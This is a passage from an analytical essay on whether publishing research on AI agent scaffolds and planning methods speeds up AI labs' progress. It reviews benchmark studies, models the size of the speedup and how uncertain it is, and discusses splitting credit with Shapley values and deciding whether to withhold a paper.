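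Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage on METR's tasks, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned these scaffolds for their own models. But people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they run, which METR's tasks didn't allow. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, so an elaborate planning scaffold may help one company's model and hinder another's.

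### Scaffolds that still help strong models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found no general support for its preregistered prediction that the choice of scaffold matters less as models improve. That prediction would follow if models were learning to plan for themselves. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, the largest in the study.

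That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software defect. Counting those runs as wrong answers makes the gap 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. More importantly, Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced planning that the models had already learned to do. If so, the gap is weak evidence about the agents that customers use.

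Other studies have found that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. In *ReCreate* (2026), the best of five human-designed scaffolds solved 147 software problems with one model, and the five together solved 184. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested agents on reproducing published research. Choosing the best scaffold for each task afterwards gave both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. Some of this gain is luck, because five attempts in a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt. A lab serving customers also has to choose a scaffold before seeing the results. Still, a method for predicting which scaffold suits a task could be useful even with a strong model.

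Better evidence comes from a method that its inventor retested on newer models. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The agent writes a program that simulates the game, then checks the program by replaying its past moves and comparing the predicted screens with the real ones. The program is an unusual kind of learned world model because the agent learns it by writing code during the game.

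Two months later, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared the full method with an agent that only had to keep written notes about the game. The score, out of 100, combines levels completed with the number of moves used.

| Model and reasoning effort | Written notes | World model with checks | Gain | Token cost compared with notes |
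|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | 99.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | 98.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 times |

The full method did best every time, so it was still useful with newer models, but switching to a better model usually helped more. At extra-high effort, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 32 points to the agent with written notes, while giving GPT-5.4 the world model added 13. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with notes alone and used slightly fewer tokens than at extra-high effort, whereas adding the world model more than tripled the cost.

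The replay checks probably matter more than the simulation. When Rodionov required a simulation program but no replay checks, GPT-5.5 scored lower than it did with notes, by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra high. Replay checks bring in information from the real game, which can expose mistakes that an unchecked simulation would repeat. But the full method also included ready-made templates and prompts to simplify the program, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the checks. Each agent played each game only once, and the GPT-5.6 runs used an updated scaffold. The games were public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so both models may have seen them in training.

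A much smaller change also helped. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) told an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded it of the goal and let it continue, without offering advice about the game. This raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each tested at two effort settings, but had small and mixed effects on practical command-line tasks. The agent also used more tokens, so part of the gain may come from working longer.

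In the same study, agents got seven practice mazes before a final one. The practice made GPT-5.5 worse but helped GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort. A method that fails on one model can therefore work on the next.

### Parts that labs remove and parts they keep

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described removing parts of a scaffold as new models came out. The scaffold built whole applications from a short request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it believed it was running out of room for text, so an earlier version of the scaffold regularly cleared the model's input and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineer dropped the restarts. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into separate stages.

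The planner and the evaluator stayed. The planner expanded the request into a full specification, and without it the model built an application with fewer features. The evaluator clicked through the finished application and reported faults, but it was worth using only for tasks at the edge of what the model could do. This is one engineer's judgment about one system, but Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives developers the same general advice, which is to retest, as Claude improves, what they assume it can't do.

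A lab may not need outsiders to write the scaffolds that are still useful. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on tests of reasoning about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold inspired by human methods. When the model being helped was stronger, it had less room to improve, and a scaffold was more likely to disturb answers it already got right.

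Some methods last because they become a standard part of building or training agents, as ReAct's alternation of reasoning and action has. METR still uses a ReAct scaffold and describes Codex as similar, and Yao's essay includes reasoning before acting in the general recipe. Latent Space, a technology publication, notes that ReAct also works better when developers train the model on it. More training therefore strengthened ReAct, whereas it made o1-ioi's selection method unnecessary.

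A scaffold can also help train a model that later works without it. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model writes guidance for a small model during reinforcement learning and revises it as the small model's mistakes change. The researchers then tested the small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2024, without guidance on a text game about household tasks. The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which succeeded 86.7% of the time. But giving guidance in every group of training attempts lowered success to 86.0%, and using unvalidated guidance lowered it to 79.8%. A larger model may need such help less.

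The household game, ALFWorld, came out in 2020, and the ReAct paper used it too. It has outlasted several generations of models because a training environment supplies tasks and a way to grade them, which are still needed to train better models. A university group that built a realistic travel website for agents to practise on might therefore speed up the labs for longer than one that published a clever method for choosing what to click. For people who want more time to prepare, such environments are at least as much of a concern as scaffolds.

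### Which planning ideas are likely to last

Training most easily replaces a scaffold when the model already has the information it needs and a developer can cheaply grade thousands of attempts. The researcher's click-predicting agent meets both conditions. It uses the same language model to predict the page each click would lead to and then to choose a click, so a trained model can make the same comparison in its own reasoning. A lab can also have the model practise bookings on copies of websites and grade the results.

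A planning method should last longer if it gives the agent information that more reasoning can't supply. A replay check does this by comparing a plan's assumptions with what actually happened. A world model trained on robot recordings that the language model has never seen would also do this. LeCun hopes this kind of system will overtake language models.

Results on an old model can't show whether a planning method will keep helping as models improve. Rodionov's full method produced a gain of 13 points on GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, but only 2.3 on GPT-5.5 at the same effort. The researcher should therefore test her scaffold on at least two successive models and compare it with letting each model think for longer at the same cost. If the gain shrinks sharply on the newer model, the lab may have little use for her method by the time it could adopt it. Even a steady gain leaves some doubt,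 because she can't yet test the method on the lab's next model.

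## How much the estimates move when assumptions change

The researcher has to guess most of the model's other inputs too, but she can find out which guesses matter most by changing one at a time.

Suppose again that her method is worth two months of progress and that a lab takes two months to adopt it. The lab would otherwise have had its own version in use after six months, so the head start is four months. Suppose also a 50% chance of any lab adopting the method. That figure is a placeholder, because labs don't publish how many outside methods they use. Payback is then 0.2, close to the earlier estimate for 2026.

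The earlier version of the model made the lab faster by a fixed percentage during the head start, however good the method was. A better method should help more, so assume that each month of value makes the lab 0.5% faster. Her two-month method then makes it 1% faster, which lies between the generous 5% used at first and the 0.3% that Christiano guessed for his own work. The long-run speedup is now a product of five factors:

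speedup = chance of adoption × value × knock-on effect per month of value × head start × (1 − payback)

With these numbers, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.005 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.016 months, or about 12 hours. The paper brings a milestone that falls during the head start forward by much more, by the method's full value up to the length of the head start. After allowing for the 50% chance of adoption, that averages about 30 days.

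| What changes | Speedup for agents due during the head start | Speedup for agents due years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 days | 12 hours |
| Lead time of 2 months or less | None | None |
| Lead time of 3 months | 15 days | 3 hours |
| Lead time of 3 years | 30 days | 4 days |
| Value of half a month | 8 days | 3 hours |
| Value of 6 months | 61 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% chance of adoption | 6 days | 2 hours |
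| 90% chance of adoption | 55 days | 21 hours |
| Lab 0.3% faster instead of 1% | 30 days | 4 hours |
| Lab 5% faster instead of 1% | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| Payback of 0.9 | 30 days | 1.5 hours |
| Payback of −0.5 | 30 days | 22 hours |

For agents due years later, lead time affects the estimated speedup more than any other assumption. This is partly because its range in the table is wide, but it would still matter most if every range were equally wide. Doubling the value, the chance of adoption or the knock-on effect doubles the long-run speedup. Doubling the lead time from six months to twelve multiplies the speedup by 2.5, because the lab still takes two months to adopt the work, so the time saved rises from four months to ten.

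A longer lead time also makes dangerous agents more likely to arrive during the head start. Suppose they are equally likely to arrive in any of the next sixty months. With a six-month lead time, the chance that they arrive during the four-month head start is only about 7%, and the expected speedup is about two and a half days. With a three-year lead time, the chance is 57%, and the expected speedup is about twenty days.

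Most of these inputs change the size of the effect without changing whether it is good or bad. If a later day of safety work is worth twice as much as a day now, her paper does long-run harm when payback is below 0.5 and good when it is above. At the central payback of 0.2 the paper does harm, and a longer lead time only makes the harm larger. Someone who thinks publishing is good and someone who thinks it is bad may therefore agree about lead time, adoption and value, and disagree only about payback or about how much later time is worth. (Payback makes no difference for agents due during the head start.)

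### When several guesses are uncertain at once

The table changes one input at a time, but the researcher could be wrong about all five. Suppose she is 90% sure that each input lies between a third and three times her guess. If all five guesses were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, her answer would be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out.

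Suppose the five factors are independent and each is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. Suppose also that each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The variances of the logarithms add, so the errors partly cancel and the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3 to the power √5, or about 12, either way. Her estimate of 12 hours becomes a range from one hour to six days.

Greater uncertainty also raises the mean further above the median. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. Here σ is about 1.49, so the mean is about three times the 12-hour median, or 36 hours. The table shows how the estimates change for people who start from the same median but are more or less sure of the five factors.

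| Uncertainty in each factor | Uncertainty in the product | Mean speedup | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times either way | 5 times | 19 hours | 24% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 1.5 days | 44% |
| 5 times | 37 times | 5.5 days | 71% |
| 10 times | 172 times | 67 days | 93% |

Two people can therefore agree that a typical planning paper speeds up agents by half a day and still disagree about whether the average is 19 hours or two months. They disagree about the rare paper that a lab would have missed for years and that turns out to be valuable. In the earlier example of a hundred papers, 99 saved a day each and one saved two years, so that one paper accounted for 88% of the time saved.

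The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the chance of adoption can't rise to ten times 50% and nobody has checked whether the highest speedups are possible. The top 5% of outcomes account for 93% of the average, so the average is mostly a guess about those outcomes.

The factors are probably not independent either. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 in each factor would combine to a factor of 38 either way, and the mean would be about 12 times the median. But some of the correlations are probably negative. More people look for a valuable method, which shortens the lead time. Labs may be slow to see the value of an unfashionable method, which would lengthen its lead time but also make them less likely to adopt it.

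Single best guesses hide this uncertainty. People have estimated the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying guesses about factors such as how many planets support life, and are then puzzled that astronomers have found none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) replaces each guess in a toy version of this calculation with a uniform range from 0 to 0.2, and shows that the single guesses understated the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude. Reporting only "12 hours" for a planning paper similarly hides the large chance that it has almost no effect and the small chance that it matters a great deal.

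The researcher also knows more about her own paper than about one drawn at random. If her scaffold combines known parts and other teams are publishing similar ones within weeks, she should put less weight on the extreme cases than a funder who supports a hundred unknown projects. Someone with a new way to train stacked world models should put more weight on them.

### Can the claimed effects add up?

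Christiano challenged Habryka's large estimate for ChatGPT by adding it to the other claimed effects and comparing the sum with the whole change. He then conceded that effect sizes, unlike variances, needn't add up to the total. Habryka said he had also been thinking about the maths a bit wrong, though he thought he had allowed for this intuitively.

The correction applies to independent events that could have either sped up or slowed down progress, but planning papers mostly speed it up. If a hundred papers each independently bring agents three days closer, together they bring them 300 days closer. The correction therefore supports a large estimate more strongly for a surprise hit like ChatGPT than for a steady stream of useful papers.

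Another weakness of the check, well known to epidemiologists, is that the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call this rebuttal fallacious because one case of cancer can have several causes, and write that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit". If a cancer needed both smoking and asbestos, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts in full towards both.

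A made-up example in Pearce and Greenland (2023), *On causal and preventive interdependence*, shows how large the double counting can be. Of 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos, 35 get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, nine get it because of smoking alone, four because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the combination. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25. These add up to 55, but removing both prevents only 34, because the sum counts the 21 combination cases twice.

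Planning methods can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose one group publishes a world model for websites and another publishes a search method that uses it. Together they bring agents ten days closer, but neither helps without the other. Each group can truthfully say that the ten days would have been lost without its paper, so their claims add up to twenty days.

So the credit can total more than 100% without anyone being wrong, but only if the causes needed each other, which people can check. ChatGPT clearly needed both a good language model and some way to make it follow instructions. But human feedback and training on good example conversations were alternative ways to make it follow instructions, so large credit for both would be suspicious.

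The combined effect of all the papers sets a firmer limit on the average effect of one. Suppose all outside planning research brings agents six months closer, and consists of a hundred papers that don't depend on or substitute for each other. Those papers can't save more than about 1.8 days each on average. Anyone who claims that a typical paper saves a month has to explain which other papers it depended on, or argue that the total is more than six months.

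### One group or the whole outside field

The sum of the outside groups' separate effects can also fall far short of their combined effect. In the earlier example, twenty groups looking for the same method took six months on average to find it. Suppose ten are outside groups and ten are lab teams. Removing one outside group lengthens the average wait by about ten days, so the ten separate effects add up to about 100 days. The average wait grows by six months, to twelve, if all ten are removed.

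Each outside group speeds up the method by about ten days, which adds up to about 96 days for the ten of them. But if all ten were removed, leaving only the labs, the method would take six months longer, nearly twice that sum. The sum is smaller because the groups can stand in for each other, so when one is removed, the other nine do much the same job.

Which figure to use depends on who is making the decision. A student choosing whether to join one of these groups should use ten days or less, since the group will probably carry on without the student. A government considering a rule that would stop all ten groups from publishing should start from six months. Critics of outside research sometimes quote the six-month figure to an individual researcher, and researchers sometimes answer criticism of the whole field with the ten-day figure. Both confuse the effect of losing one researcher or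 group with the effect of losing all ten groups.

The gap between the effect of removing groups one at a time and the effect of removing them together is widest when the groups have already finished the work. Suppose two outside groups are about to publish the same planning method on the same day, and either paper alone would bring agents 12 days sooner. Removing both groups would delay agents by 12 days, but removing only one would cause no delay because the other would still publish the method.

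### Splitting the credit

It seems odd that neither group has any effect when together they cause 12 days of speedup. For such cases, Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a rule from cooperative game theory. A group's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the groups arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If group A arrives first, it adds 12 days and group B adds nothing. If B arrives first, B adds the 12 days and A adds nothing. Each group's average is six days.

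Shapley values always add up to the total, and equivalent contributors always get equal credit. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other. By the usual comparison, neither had any effect, but under Shapley values each gets half the credit. Sempere also imagined ten people who all copy and release GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where the first release does all the damage. Each person gets a tenth of the blame under Shapley values and none under the usual comparison.

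The split depends on who counts as a contributor, even if the papers and their effects stay the same. The two planning papers have no effect unless a lab adopts the method, so the lab could be counted too. It would then add the 12 days in the four of six possible orders where at least one outside group comes before it. The lab's share would be eight days, and each outside group's share would fall from six days to two.

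Sempere found the same problem in an example about vaccination in India, where a charity's reminders increase vaccinations. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

A fair division of credit would be useful for awarding prizes or judging a group's record. Sempere goes further and argues that people should choose whatever gives them the highest Shapley value. Suppose twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Once they are all in the joint project, any one person leaving would destroy 100 to gain 10, so they all stay. But each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so choosing by Shapley value would lead them to the separate projects, which are the better choice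 because they are worth 200 in total.

But following the rule leads to bad choices when groups duplicate work. Suppose two groups are about to release the same safety tool, worth 12 days of safety work, and a third group could either release a copy or build a different tool worth three days. The third group would get four days of credit for releasing a copy, because the three groups would split the 12 days equally, but only three for building the different tool. A group that wanted the most credit would release the copy, and the world would get 12 days of extra safety work instead of 15.

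The usual comparison gives the right answer here because it measures what the third group's choice would change. It also gives the right answer for the researcher if another group is certain to publish her method tomorrow. Her Shapley value would be six days of harm, but if she withheld her paper, she would lose it without preventing any of that harm.

### When others might hold back too

But she can rarely be certain what the other group will do. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *What We Together Do* (1988). He had earlier argued that when two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, only what they did together can explain why they acted wrongly. In the later draft, he decided that people never need to appeal to what a group does. He thought each person should instead choose the act with the best expected results, given what they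 have reason to believe about everyone else.

This may still be a reason to hold back. If two people are doing something harmful and neither can prevent the harm alone, stopping can't make things worse, and it helps if the other person also stops. Parfit concluded that if people lose nothing by stopping, even the slightest chance that enough others will stop is a sufficient reason to do so. If they would lose something, each person has to predict what the others will do.

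Holding back has a downside for the researcher, but she can estimate the benefit. If there is a 10% chance that the other group will also hold back, withholding her paper prevents an expected 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 days of speedup. If she can raise that chance to 50% by talking to them first, withholding it prevents an expected six days. Contacting the other group may therefore matter more than anything she decides alone.

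With more groups, the results become harder to learn from. If ten groups have the same idea, persuading them to keep quiet has no effect until all ten agree. A funder who paid nine groups to delay publication and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that paying the tenth would also achieve nothing. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a similar mistake by charity evaluators, who often assume that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. They imagine a farmer who needs two workers to lift a heavy rock. She tries with one, sees no result, and concludes that hiring another would be pointless.

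Côté and Steuwer note that Shapley values can handle such cases in principle, but need far more information than anyone has about aid projects. The same is true of AI research. Calculating Shapley values for ten groups means estimating when agents would arrive under each of 1,024 combinations of groups, and people can't yet agree on the date for even one.

### Reporting an estimate

A speedup estimate means little without its baseline, the alternative it compares the world with. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, makes this point about estimates of how many deaths obesity causes. Deaths would fall by a different amount if people lost weight through better diet and exercise than if they lost it through liposuction, so the estimate depends on the assumed method of weight loss.

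The estimate also depends on what would have happened if she hadn't published her paper when she did. She might never have had the idea, or she might have kept it secret, shared it only with safety researchers, or published it later. If labs would have been using the method after six months anyway, delaying publication by four months removes the whole head start her paper gives them. If they would have needed three years, the same delay removes only four months of a 34-month head start. An estimate should therefore state which alternative it assumes, whose behaviour it holds fixed, which lab it covers, and the date of the milestone.

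An estimate should also include a range, and both the median and the mean if they are far apart. Readers who see only the median will underrate the rare decisive paper, and those who see only the mean may think every paper matters that much.

Finally, the estimate should name an observation that would change it. Suppose the researcher thinks the average wait for someone else to publish her method is equally likely to be six months or three years. If someone publishes it within a month, the probability that the average is six months rises to about 85%. If nobody has published it after a year, the probability that the average is three years rises to about 84%. The lack of a publication is weaker evidence about labs, which may have the method and not publish it. She can observe this only while she holds her paper back, because once it is out nobody has a reason to invent the method again.

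A researcher might estimate that publishing a planning method, rather than keeping it secret while every other group carries on as before, would bring agents due in 2030 forward by about 12 hours. Her 90% range might run from one hour to six days, with a mean of a day and a half. Agents due within the next few months could arrive about a month sooner. If dated records showed that a lab was already using the method, her estimate for that lab would fall to zero.
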